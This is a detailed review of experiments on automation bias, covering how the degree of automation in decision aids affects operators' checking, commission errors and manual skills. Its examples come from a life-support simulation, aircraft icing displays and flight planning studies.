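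Without an aid, a student opens tank levels, flow rates and history graphs to identify the fault, picks the matching repair from a menu, and controls the subsystem by hand while the repair runs. Information analysis support only names the fault, action selection support also lists the steps to take, and action implementation support carries them out once the student confirms.

The students spent four and a half hours learning the system on the first day and passed a test on it. On the second day they practised with their aid, which made no mistakes during practice. The researchers told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

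The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in Blocks 1 and 5. The three aided groups had their aid in Blocks 2, 3 and 4, and it diagnosed all 18 faults correctly. A seventh fault occurred at the end of Block 4, and the aid misdiagnosed it. This was the first time the aid had failed for any of the 42 students who had one. The manual group handled the same fault without an aid.

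### What the aids improved

In Block 1, the groups correctly identified 81% to 87% of faults at the first attempt. The aids raised this to about 100% in the next three blocks, while the manual group improved only slightly, to an average of 91%.

The most automated aid helped students most. With it, they ordered the correct repair an average of 20.9 seconds after the alarm, compared with 28.3 seconds with information analysis support and 28.5 seconds with action selection support. Oxygen was also outside its limits for less time, at 103 seconds compared with 143 and 138 seconds with the other two aids. Students' self-rated workload fell the most with this aid too.

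The oxygen result is unsurprising, because only the most automated aid controlled the subsystem during a repair. The faster repair orders are more puzzling, because all three aids gave the same support for identifying the fault. Manzey and colleagues concluded that students accepted the most automated aid's diagnosis more quickly.

### Time spent checking

The researchers measured verification time from the alarm to the student's first repair order, whether or not the order was correct. This time was significantly shorter with action implementation support than with information analysis support, which seems to support the first link of the prediction.

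But this measure is almost the same as the one behind the 20.9 seconds, which was the time from the alarm to the first *correct* order. While the aid was working properly, nearly every first order was correct, so both measurements usually ended at the same moment. The same seven or so seconds therefore appear twice in the results, once as a benefit (faster fault identification) and once as a drawback (less time spent checking).

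Some of those seconds may not have been spent checking. The measured time also included the time students with the two less automated aids took to find the right repair in the menu, while students with the most automated aid only had to confirm. If finding the repair took five seconds, for example, that would account for most of the difference.

Manzey and colleagues nearly make this point when discussing the 2002 experiment by Lorenz and three colleagues, who found no such time saving in essentially the same task. The most automated aid in that experiment waited a fixed time for a veto before it acted, so students could not speed it up by confirming quickly. A better measure of checking time would stop when the student opened the last reading. The researchers probably had the data for this, because the software logged every mouse click.

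The timings also bear on *why* people might check less. Average times with the two less automated aids differed by only 0.2 seconds, so students sped up only when the aid carried out actions as well as recommending them. If this reflects less checking, it counts against the idea that people stop checking once they no longer have to plan a response, and in favour of reduced responsibility or lost practice. However, the confirm button was introduced at the same step and could explain the faster times. Planning was also a small part of the work in this simulation because each diagnosis led to its own repair order, so a recommendation saved these students much less thinking than it would save a doctor choosing between treatments.

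### Which readings the students opened

The record of opened readings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how long the student took to order a repair. On average, students opened 93.5% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. This figure did not differ significantly between the three aids or from block to block.

Students did cut back on readings that were useful but not strictly needed, and they did so to a similar extent with all three aids. The researchers describe this as optimisation, which seems fair, because a student who drops redundant readings and keeps the essential ones saves time without becoming more likely to miss an error.

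The aids differed only when a diagnosis was hard to confirm:

| Difficulty of the check | What a full check required | Average completed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two readings | 97.6% |
| Medium | Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| High | Two readings and two interventions in the system | 91.1% |

At low and medium difficulty, checking was about equally complete with all three aids. At high difficulty, students with action implementation support completed significantly fewer of the steps than those with the other aids, mostly because they skipped the interventions.

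This is the experiment's only clear support for the first link, and it is moderately strong. The interaction between difficulty and type of aid had a p-value below 0.01, so chance alone would produce an interaction this strong in fewer than 1 in 100 experiments. The separate comparison for the hardest checks was weaker evidence (p < 0.04). It was one of three such comparisons, and a strict correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017. Because interventions are slow, skipping them would also account for some of the time that students with this aid saved.

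### Who followed the wrong diagnosis

At the end of Block 4, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis: six with information analysis support (42.9%), seven with action selection support (50%) and five with action implementation support (35.7%). Contrary to the prediction, the group with the most automated aid made the fewest errors, but the differences were not significant.

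In the manual group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, about as good as their results on other faults, so this one was not unusually hard. The gap between 18 of 42 with an aid and 1 of 14 without one is also unlikely to be due to chance. If having an aid made no difference, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be about 2% by a standard exact test.

The aids were still worth having in this simulation. Students without an aid got about 9% of ordinary faults wrong at the first attempt, while aided students got almost none wrong as long as the aid was right. If 43% of people follow a wrong diagnosis, an aid leads to fewer wrong repairs overall unless more than about one in five of its diagnoses is wrong. This assumes that all wrong repairs are equally serious, which they often aren't outside a simulation.

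The most surprising finding, from the click records, was that 11 of the 18 students who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had not opened them all. Students who made the error and students who avoided it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary readings they opened.

This is a serious problem for the second link, which attributes commission errors to reduced checking. Even if full checks had prevented the errors of all seven students who checked incompletely, the other 11 would still have followed the wrong diagnosis. The error rate would have fallen only from 43% to 26%.

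The two groups of students did differ in how long they spent on each reading, but only when the aid was wrong. Those who rejected its diagnosis then spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace.

Looking longer may prevent commission errors, but it may equally be a result of noticing that something is wrong. A student who notices that a reading doesn't fit the diagnosis will naturally stop and study it. If that explains the extra time, telling people to look longer would not help them notice the problem. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the other students had looked without taking anything in, and ran a second experiment partly to find out.

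### What one wrong diagnosis could test

All three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis at the same point, and the researchers counted a commission error as soon as the student sent the corresponding repair order, so the extra functions of the more automated aids had little opportunity to cause further errors. A different failure, such as a correct diagnosis followed by a wrong recommendation, would have affected only the two aids that recommend actions.

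The wrong diagnosis also seems not to have tested the one known weakness of the group with the most automated aid. These students skipped interventions on the hardest checks, but they opened about as many readings as everyone else. According to Manzey and colleagues, the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A student could therefore discover the mistake without intervening. Testing whether skipping interventions leads to commission errors would have required a wrong diagnosis that only an intervention could expose.

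So the experiment doesn't rule out that more automation leads to less checking and, through that, to more errors, because the reduced checking appeared in one place and the test for errors was in another.

### How large a difference could the experiment have detected?

Each aid's error rate comes from 14 students, who each received one wrong diagnosis and either followed it or didn't. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates compatible with each result.

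| Group | Wrong repair orders | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information analysis support | 6 of 14 | 43% | 21% to 67% |
| Action selection support | 7 of 14 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Action implementation support | 5 of 14 | 36% | 16% to 61% |
| No aid | 1 of 14 | 7% | 1% to 31% |

The intervals for the three aids overlap almost entirely. The prediction concerns the difference between the most and the least automated aid. The error rate was 7 percentage points lower with the most automated aid, but the interval for this difference runs from 38 points lower to 26 points higher. That range easily includes an increase of 20 points, which would be a serious concern in a control room.

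The experiment had low statistical power, meaning it was unlikely to detect a real difference unless that difference was large. With 14 people per group and the usual 5% significance threshold, a comparison of two aids has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 50 percentage points, such as 25% against 75%. For a difference of 20 points, such as 40% against 60%, the chance is about 19%.

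| True error rates with two aids | Chance of a significant result with 14 people per aid |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 19% |
| 35% and 65% | 36% |
| 25% and 75% | 80% |

Finding no significant difference here is therefore a much weaker result than finding no difference. The distinction also matters for *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013), which summarises the effects in 18 experiments by their statistical significance.

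The result is still some evidence against a large increase in errors, although it can't exclude one. If the true error rates were 35% with information analysis support and 55% with action implementation support, the group with the more automated aid would make fewer errors than the other group in only about one experiment in ten.

A more powerful experiment would need about 97 people per aid to detect a difference of 20 points with 80% power. Each student spent nine hours on this experiment, so three groups of that size would take more than 2,600 hours. Giving each student several wrong diagnoses would take much less time, but people become more careful after the first one, so only the first shows how they treat an aid that has never been wrong before.

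### The same comparison after a night without sleep

The same three researchers also compared the least and the most automated of these aids in an experiment published in 2011. They gave 16 students information analysis support and another 16 action implementation support. Each student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students with each aid did the night session first. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, after correctly diagnosing 36 faults.

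The degree of automation had no significant effect on verification time, on the share of necessary readings that students opened, or on commission errors. The test reused two aids from the larger experiment, and the more automated one again let students confirm with a click. If the click, or a lasting tendency to check less, had produced the seven-second reduction in verification time in the larger experiment, the reduction should have reappeared. The earlier reduction may therefore have been partly due to chance.

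This experiment was even less sensitive to commission errors than the other one. Only 16 students received the wrong diagnosis during the day, eight with each aid, and a comparison of two groups of eight would reliably detect a difference only if it was about 65 percentage points or more.

Lack of sleep made a clear difference:

| | By day | After a night awake |
|---|---|---|
| Average verification time | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
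| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students became more careful when tired. The researchers had expected that they might save effort by leaning on the aid, and the integrated model of complacency also holds that a person's state can make neglect more likely. The students rated the work as more effortful at night and responded more slowly to one of the side tasks, which suggests that they put the main task ahead of other things. The researchers think the students were well aware that they were tired and compensated for it, and perhaps also kept busy to stay awake. One bad night in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how someone behaves on their fifth night shift in a quiet control room, and the comparison of error rates is based on eight errors in total.

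This experiment also supported the second link more strongly than the larger experiment did. Among the students who met the wrong diagnosis by day, the nine who rejected it had all opened every necessary reading, while the seven who followed it had opened 61.5% on average. Those seven had also checked less throughout the session, and their checking declined as it went on. In the larger experiment, most of the students who made the error had checked everything. The two experiments used the same simulation and a very similar procedure, so their results probably differ partly because samples of this size vary.

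### Working without the aid again

The part of the prediction about return-to-manual performance had more support. In Block 5 of the larger experiment, students who had used either of the less automated aids kept oxygen within its limits better than they had in Block 1. Students who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than before. The researchers found a significant difference when they merged the two less automated groups, which had both controlled the subsystem by hand throughout. They call the evidence weak, and it concerned only control of the subsystem, not diagnosis.

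The 2011 experiment had a similar result for tired operators. After a night awake, students who had used action implementation support had considerably more trouble diagnosing faults by hand than they did during the day, but students who had used information analysis support did not.

The drawbacks of more automation were therefore clearest in work that the students no longer did themselves. This could be true even if more automation did not change how readily they believed a diagnosis.

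### Other samples

Commission error rates vary so much between samples that the differences between the three aids look small. In two earlier process-control experiments from the Berlin laboratory, the aid diagnosed the fault and suggested steps for dealing with it. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 75% in the other. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, who tested 24 people. In the four-group experiment, 36% of students made a commission error with the most automated aid, compared with 20% of those who met their first failure in the follow-up by the same researchers. Because rates vary this much even for similar or identical aids, researchers have to compare the aids within one large sample, rather than across experiments, to learn the effect of automation.

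The two direct comparisons are also not independent. Both were part of Juliane Reichenbach's doctoral work at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and both tested engineering students on AutoCAMS.

A later experiment in virtual reality did find less checking with more automation. Sixty-five people had to diagnose harmful atmospheric conditions on another planet before they crossed a ramp. One aid only narrowed the six harmful conditions to three. The other named the condition and recommended the protective coating for the ramp. People with the more automated aid opened fewer of the necessary readings, whether the ramp was half a metre or 70 metres above the virtual ground. The aids never gave a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could not measure commission errors.

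In the virtual reality experiment, people with the less automated aid needed at least two readings to finish the diagnosis, while people with the more automated aid already had a full diagnosis and opened readings only to verify it. All three aids in AutoCAMS gave a full diagnosis, so none of the students needed the readings to carry on with the repair. This may be why checking fell so clearly in the virtual reality experiment and hardly at all in AutoCAMS.

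## Why do people follow wrong advice after looking at the evidence against it?

In the four-group experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Either they noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, or they opened the readings without taking them in. The researchers ran a second experiment partly to find out which.

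### Three routes to one error

Suppose an aid diagnoses internal bleeding in a patient who is having an allergic reaction. A scan shows no bleeding, but the doctor confirms the diagnosis anyway. The doctor may not have opened the scan, which is incomplete checking. Or the doctor may have studied the scan, seen that it didn't fit, and trusted the aid more. This is discounting, and it can be reasonable because scans can be wrong too. In the life-support simulation, for example, a defective sensor was one of the possible faults. The remaining possibility is looking without seeing, where the doctor opens the scan out of habit but doesn't notice that it is clear.

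These routes all end in the same wrong confirmation, but they should leave different traces:

| Route | Log of opened readings | Time spent on each reading | Answers to questions straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | At least one necessary reading is missing | No clear expectation | The person can't report the missing reading |
| Discounting | Complete | Probably longer than usual, because the person noticed a conflict | The person correctly reports the contradictory reading |
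| Looking without seeing | Complete | About the same as when the aid is right | The person can't report the reading, or reports it wrongly |

The log identifies incomplete checking but can't separate discounting from looking without seeing. For that, researchers need some evidence of what the person noticed.

Timing offers a little evidence. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the four-group experiment did not, on average, slow down over the readings. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students had noticed nothing, since someone weighing a contradiction would probably pause, but they did not regard it as conclusive. The average covered all 18 students who made the error, including the seven who hadn't opened everything. Two or three students could have paused and then discounted what they saw without noticeably changing that average.

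### Stopping the simulation to ask

In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid, which gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so nobody could guess when the session would end.

As soon as a student confirmed or rejected that last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. They then compared the answers with the log of mouse clicks. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

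| What the student had done | Students | Share of errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at least one necessary reading unopened | 6 | 55% | 28% to 79% |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 | 36% | 15% to 65% |
| Opened them all and correctly reported the contradiction | 1 | 9% | 2% to 38% |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. It had actually been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although the student was logged opening both. The one student who knew about the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid.

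Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who followed it. If following the aid had nothing to do with recall, the chance of a split this uneven would be about 2 in 10,000.

So the usual rate of forgetting in this task probably doesn't fully explain why these students failed to report the readings. But the intervals are wide, so it is still very uncertain how common each route is. The categories also overlap, because Manzey and colleagues counted a student as an incomplete checker whenever a necessary reading was missing, even if the student had also looked inattentively at the open readings or had seen one that contradicted the aid and ignored it.

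### How common is discounting?

One student in 11 is too few to rule out discounting, but Skitka tested it separately with a method that didn't require students to check anything. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

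Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, but it should be well above zero if people discount other evidence in favour of a computer. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and they had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. In a similar story about a car with an overheating engine, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

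People varied more than the averages suggest. In the aircraft story, the most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33. A score of +0.33 means following the computer in 12 of the 18 choices. Some people may therefore tend to discount gauges, even if people in general do not.

The experiment counts against discounting, but it doesn't fully support Skitka's conclusion that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources before acting. The stories told students exactly what the gauges showed, so neither incomplete checking nor looking without seeing could occur, and the result can't distinguish between those two explanations. The emergencies were also imagined, and students were given written figures for each source's reliability, which a pilot in a smoky cockpit doesn't have.

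### Forgetting, expectation and misunderstanding

The evidence that people look at a reading without taking it in depends heavily on recall, but people can also take in a reading and then forget it. The students who rejected the diagnosis did so because of the nitrogen flow, which gave them a good reason to remember it that the students who confirmed the diagnosis didn't have. When the researchers asked about the flow a moment later, some of the students who had confirmed the diagnosis may have worked out their answer from it.

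An experiment with airline pilots suggests that this kind of false memory is common. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. One failure was a false engine fire alarm, with none of the other signs of a fire. Every pilot shut down the engine, and afterwards 67% remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

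This result supports one part of the case for looking without seeing, because it shows that people who accept an automated warning can come to believe they saw evidence for it, much as the three students believed that the nitrogen flow was normal. But it weakens another part, because it doesn't show when the false belief formed. A pilot might misperceive the instruments before shutting down the engine. Or the pilot might read them correctly, or not look at them at all, and fill in the missing sign later while explaining the decision. Every pilot made the error, so Mosier and colleagues couldn't compare these pilots' memories with those of pilots who rejected the alarm.

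The Berlin researchers reduced this problem by asking immediately, but they couldn't remove it. Stopping some students after a correct diagnosis as well would have given them a better control. If students who had just confirmed a correct diagnosis could report the exact readings, then a failure to report them after a wrong one would be more likely to come from inattention. If they couldn't, people may just not remember unremarkable numbers after using them.

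Another approach is to question people before they decide. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe a method in which the experimenter briefly hides the display and asks for the current value of something on it. This leaves people less time to forget or reconstruct what they saw, but those who expect such questions may watch the display more closely.

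Another possible explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings contradicted the diagnosis unequivocally. That is a good argument against students having stretched an ambiguous reading to fit the diagnosis, but a weaker one against expectation having affected what they saw. Someone who has just read a diagnosis that implies a normal flow may glance at the flow and mistakenly see a normal one. Such a person is both inattentive and biased, so the two explanations can both be true. The values students recalled fit this account, but they would also fit guessing, since a student who had no idea what the flow had been would probably say it was normal.

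Of these explanations, misunderstanding is the easiest to dismiss for the students. They had practised diagnosing faults by hand and passed a test, and 77 of the 88 rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student who couldn't recall the relation between two readings may be an exception, because someone who didn't know the relation mattered would have had no reason to remember it.

### Were they looking at all?

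The click log records whether students opened a reading, but not whether they looked at it. Each reading stayed open for ten seconds, and a student could click on it and then turn to one of the side tasks. So in some of the cases that Manzey and colleagues call looking without seeing, the student may not have looked at the reading.

Eye movements can show whether people looked at the evidence. In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded them for 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. According to Mumaw and Billman, the experimenters put the flight computer into a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point. The display showed the name of the mode. Four pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked directly at the name of the wrong mode and done nothing about it.

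If the four pilots who got it right also looked, then 13 pilots looked and only four acted. But the other nine may have taken in the mode label without realising what the aircraft would do in that mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised and couldn't explain why it did, and Sarter and her co-authors found gaps in what pilots knew about the modes. Misunderstanding is a much more plausible alternative explanation here than in the life-support simulation, where the students knew what each reading meant.

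In 1997, Duley and three colleagues laid the display for an automated task over the display for a manual one, so that people doing the manual task had the automated one in front of their eyes. People still missed failures of the automation, which is hard to explain by where they were looking. Manzey and colleagues cite the experiment as an early sign of the same effect.

Neither experiment involved an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis. The pilots overlooked a wrong setting, and Duley's participants missed failures, which is closer to an omission error. The two experiments do provide evidence that people can have information about automation in view and not act on it. Mumaw and Billman give an example from the Spanair flight 5022 accident, in which the crew visually checked whether the wing flaps were set for take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong.

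Psychologists call the general phenomenon inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walking through it. The comparison with decision aids is loose, because the gorilla had nothing to do with the viewers' task, whereas the students opened the nitrogen reading to check it. Missing what it showed is more like overlooking a wrong word while proofreading a familiar sentence.

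### Trust and an earlier failure

Growing trust in the aid is an obvious possible explanation. Students who had never seen the aid fail came to trust it more but opened as many of the necessary readings as before. We would expect this if trust made them pay less attention to the readings while they kept opening them out of habit.

The errors don't fit this explanation, however, because students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five. It apparently did not take a long run of correct advice to make some students stop taking in the readings.

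Seeing the aid fail early had a clearer effect. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail (20.4%) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start (4.5%). The published p-value is below 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives just under 0.05.

Trust recovered after the early failure but never reached the level of the group that had not seen one. That group's trust fell slightly below its starting level when it saw its first failure at the end of the session. Among the students who had already seen one failure, a second lowered trust less than the first had.

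Students with an early failure also opened slightly more of the necessary readings, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from checking more fully and how much from attending more closely to the same readings.

### Equal checking can hide unequal attention

Looking without seeing means that verification has two parts, opening the information and taking it in, and a click log measures only the first.

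Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of people open every necessary reading with either of two aids. Of those people, 80% take in what they see with the less automated aid, but only 60% do with the more automated one. If everyone who skips a reading or fails to take it in follows a wrong diagnosis, the error rates are 28% and 46%. A researcher who relied on the log of opened readings would see no difference between the aids and conclude that automation had no effect on checking.

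Students opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings with all three aids, but they may not have paid attention to what they opened. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that more automation reduces verification. The Berlin measure has the same limitation, because it was meant to count students as not complacent if they had opened everything.

This doesn't support the prediction that people check more automated aids less carefully. If the more automated aids had made students much less attentive, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis. The four-group experiment found no sign of that, although it could easily have missed a moderate increase. People may look at the evidence without taking it in just as often when an aid only diagnoses.

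People can also skip checks without going on to follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues report that almost all of the students who had never seen the aid fail neglected some of their checks, but only nine of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis. Many of the others may have skipped a reading on an earlier fault, when the aid was right, but opened the one they needed on the last fault, when it was wrong.

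All 88 students used the most automated aid, so the experiment can't show whether people with more automated aids more often look at readings without taking them in. Testing this would require stopping the simulation and questioning people using each type of aid. It would also require a large sample, because the only informative cases are people who open every reading and still follow the wrong diagnosis, and only five of the 88 students did.

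## Are people misled more by an aid that recommends an action than by one that only informs?

Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in commission errors between an aid that diagnosed faults and one that also recommended repairs. In several other experiments, however, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only gave information. A plausible reason is that people do some checking while they plan a response, and they have no response to plan when the aid recommends one.

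In an early comparison in 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them, using an aid that gave the aircraft's status, a recommendation, or both. All three versions helped when they were correct, but when the aid was wrong, people who had been given only the status were affected least.

### Ice on the wings or the tail

Ice can make either the wings or the tailplane stall. Pilots recover from the two in roughly opposite ways, so using the wrong recovery makes the stall worse. Pilots also have trouble telling where the ice is. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on sight to detect ice, although pilots cannot always see the tailplane.

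Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two aids for handling in-flight icing. In a moving simulator, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which told them how to respond, and nine had no aid. The aids were right 70% of the time. Pilots could check them against the feel of the aircraft, because the simulator reproduced the shaking that real icing causes in the airframe or the controls.

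Bragg and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sarter, give the stall rates with both displays combined:

| Condition | Encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid with accurate information | 18% |
| Aid with inaccurate information | 89% |

At the reliability tested, the aids probably caused more stalls than they prevented. If 70% of the icing encounters came with accurate information, the overall stall rate with an aid was

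0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%,

compared with 30% without one. At these stall rates, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even.

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information reduced performance with both displays, and that the loss was particularly large with the command display. The loss was also particularly large when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who has rarely encountered tailplane icing has little experience to check a wrong instruction against.

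The recommendation itself may not have caused the extra harm. With only nine pilots per display, part of the difference could be chance. The displays may also have differed in whether they gave the location of the ice. According to Manzey and colleagues, the command display gave both the icing condition and the recommended response, but Bragg and colleagues describe it as giving the response where the status display gave the location. If the command display left out the location, its pilots had less information to check. Pilots with the status display could ask whether "ice on the tail" matched what they felt, whereas an instruction to pull back is harder to compare with a shaking control column. Crocoll and Coury's results suggest that missing status information can't be the whole explanation, because people who had both kinds of information were still affected more than people who had the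 status alone.

Stalls are also an imperfect measure of commission errors, because pilots could stall either by following wrong advice or by taking too long to decide whether to follow it. Manzey and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to pilots following the aids despite contradictory cues from the aircraft, but the pilots had only seconds to respond, so hesitation may have caused some of the stalls.

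A command display can mislead pilots more often than a status display and still be the better choice. Bragg and colleagues suggest that it may be better when a pilot must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action, and that a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. The choice also depends on reliability. In an invented example, pilots with a status display stall in 20% of encounters when the display is right and 80% when it is wrong, while pilots with a command display stall in 15% and 95%. The command display misleads pilots more, but it leads to fewer stalls overall if both displays are right more than 75% of the time.

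### Showing pilots how confident the aid is

Wrong advice might mislead pilots less if they knew how confident the aid was at the time. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid for icing.

The researchers told half of the pilots only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw the aid's confidence continually updated during the flight.

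An icing aid's confidence can vary for good reasons. The system that Bragg and colleagues were developing used a neural network, trained on simulated flights, to infer ice from changes in how the aircraft flew. A microburst looks very different from ice because it changes an aircraft's speed much faster. But long waves of rising and sinking air can reduce performance in much the same way as ice, so a diagnosis made in them deserves less trust.

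An overall figure doesn't show this variation. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in two-thirds of cases and 20% of the time in the rest, which is 70% overall. A pilot whose own judgement is right 60% of the time, and who knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the aid, and is right 70% of the time. A pilot who can tell the two kinds of case apart follows the aid in the first and ignores it in the second, and is right about 83% of the time, even though the aid is no better and the pilot hasn't checked anything else.

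In the experiment, pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, so part of the reduction may have come from correcting mistakes rather than avoiding them. A count of first responses, like the one Manzey and colleagues used, would miss that benefit.

The pilots with updated information also estimated the aid's accuracy better than the pilots who had been given its overall reliability, even though the second group already had the number. This suggests that people base their beliefs about an aid at least partly on their experience with it, even when the designer gives them a figure.

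### Choosing targets

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman reported an experiment that varied the degree of automation and its reliability. In a simulated military task, eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the information they needed. Three others supported the decision itself, and the most automated of these recommended a single best choice. The aids were right on either 60% or 80% of trials.

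Correct advice mainly made people faster, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy to 70%, compared with 89% when they worked unaided. Accuracy fell most when an aid that was usually right made a specific recommendation that was wrong, and less when such an aid only organised information. With the less reliable aids, wrong output of either type did harm.

So the difference between informing and recommending depended on how often the aid failed. Perhaps people who see an aid fail on four trials in ten become wary of all its output, while people who see it fail on two in ten relax, and relax more if it recommends an action. If so, the difference might be even larger for an aid that is right 99% of the time, but the experiment doesn't show that. In the life-support simulation, where the aids had never been wrong before, adding a recommendation made no clear difference.

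People in the targeting task also resisted wrong advice fairly well, choosing correctly on 70% of the trials where the aid was wrong. Pilots with inaccurate icing information avoided a stall in only 11% of encounters. These outcomes aren't strictly comparable, but the difference makes sense because a person choosing a target could look at the underlying information on the screen, while a pilot had to interpret the aircraft's shaking near the ground.

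Wrong information, unlike a wrong recommendation, does not always point to a wrong choice. If a display puts a unit 30 km from its target when the true distance is 40 km, and the next nearest unit is 60 km away, a person choosing the nearest unit will still choose the right one. Some of the apparent advantage of aids that only inform could therefore come from errors that did not affect the choice. An experiment can avoid this by having the wrong information and the wrong recommendation lead to the same wrong action, as Manzey and colleagues did by giving all three groups the same wrong diagnosis.

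### Finding a route around a storm

The experiments on icing and targets measured what people did but give little evidence of what they checked first. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) recorded both in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to think aloud while rerouting four simulated flights to avoid bad weather.

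Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel use, arrival time and the best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as no turbulence. The last ten had both tools and also received a suggested route automatically at the start of each flight. The first version only informs the pilot, while the other two recommend a route. Those two differ mainly in whether the pilot or the computer starts the process.

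On the first flight, every reasonable route went north of a line of thunderstorms. In each group that could get suggestions from the computer, nine of the ten pilots took its route. Only two of the pilots who sketched their own route chose the same one, and six chose a route that stayed further from the storm. Sketching meant choosing each leg in turn, and at one point the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, which made these pilots think about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's finished route on a national map and decided it was fine.

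This is good evidence that planning a response involves some checking. The pilots who sketched noticed the risk because they had to look closely at the map to do their part of the job. They weren't told to be more careful.

The computer's suggestions were useful on the second flight. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and added eight minutes. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion went north, the better direction.

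On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the suggestion was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. A western route was safer. This is what the pilots in each group did:

| Pilots (of 10) who... | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
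| Displayed the weather radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Displayed the winds | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Displayed the available jet routes | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Worked out detailed routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last row goes in the predicted direction, but the numbers are small. If the design made no difference, a split at least as uneven as one in ten against four in ten would occur about 30% of the time. Pilots who asked for suggestions also hardly differed from pilots who received them automatically.

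The rest of the table doesn't fit the prediction that people check an aid less carefully when it is more automated. Pilots with the automatic suggestion looked at about as much information as those who sketched, and compared more alternatives than either of the other groups. Layton and colleagues therefore reject over-reliance as an explanation, calling it and similar terms "rather shallow labels".

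Their transcripts show a different mistake. Several pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out the western route for themselves but rejected it because its last third had moderate turbulence. With no third option, they went back to the computer's route without asking whether the storms on either side of it might grow. They examined the alternative more critically than the suggestion. One of them later said he would prefer the western route.

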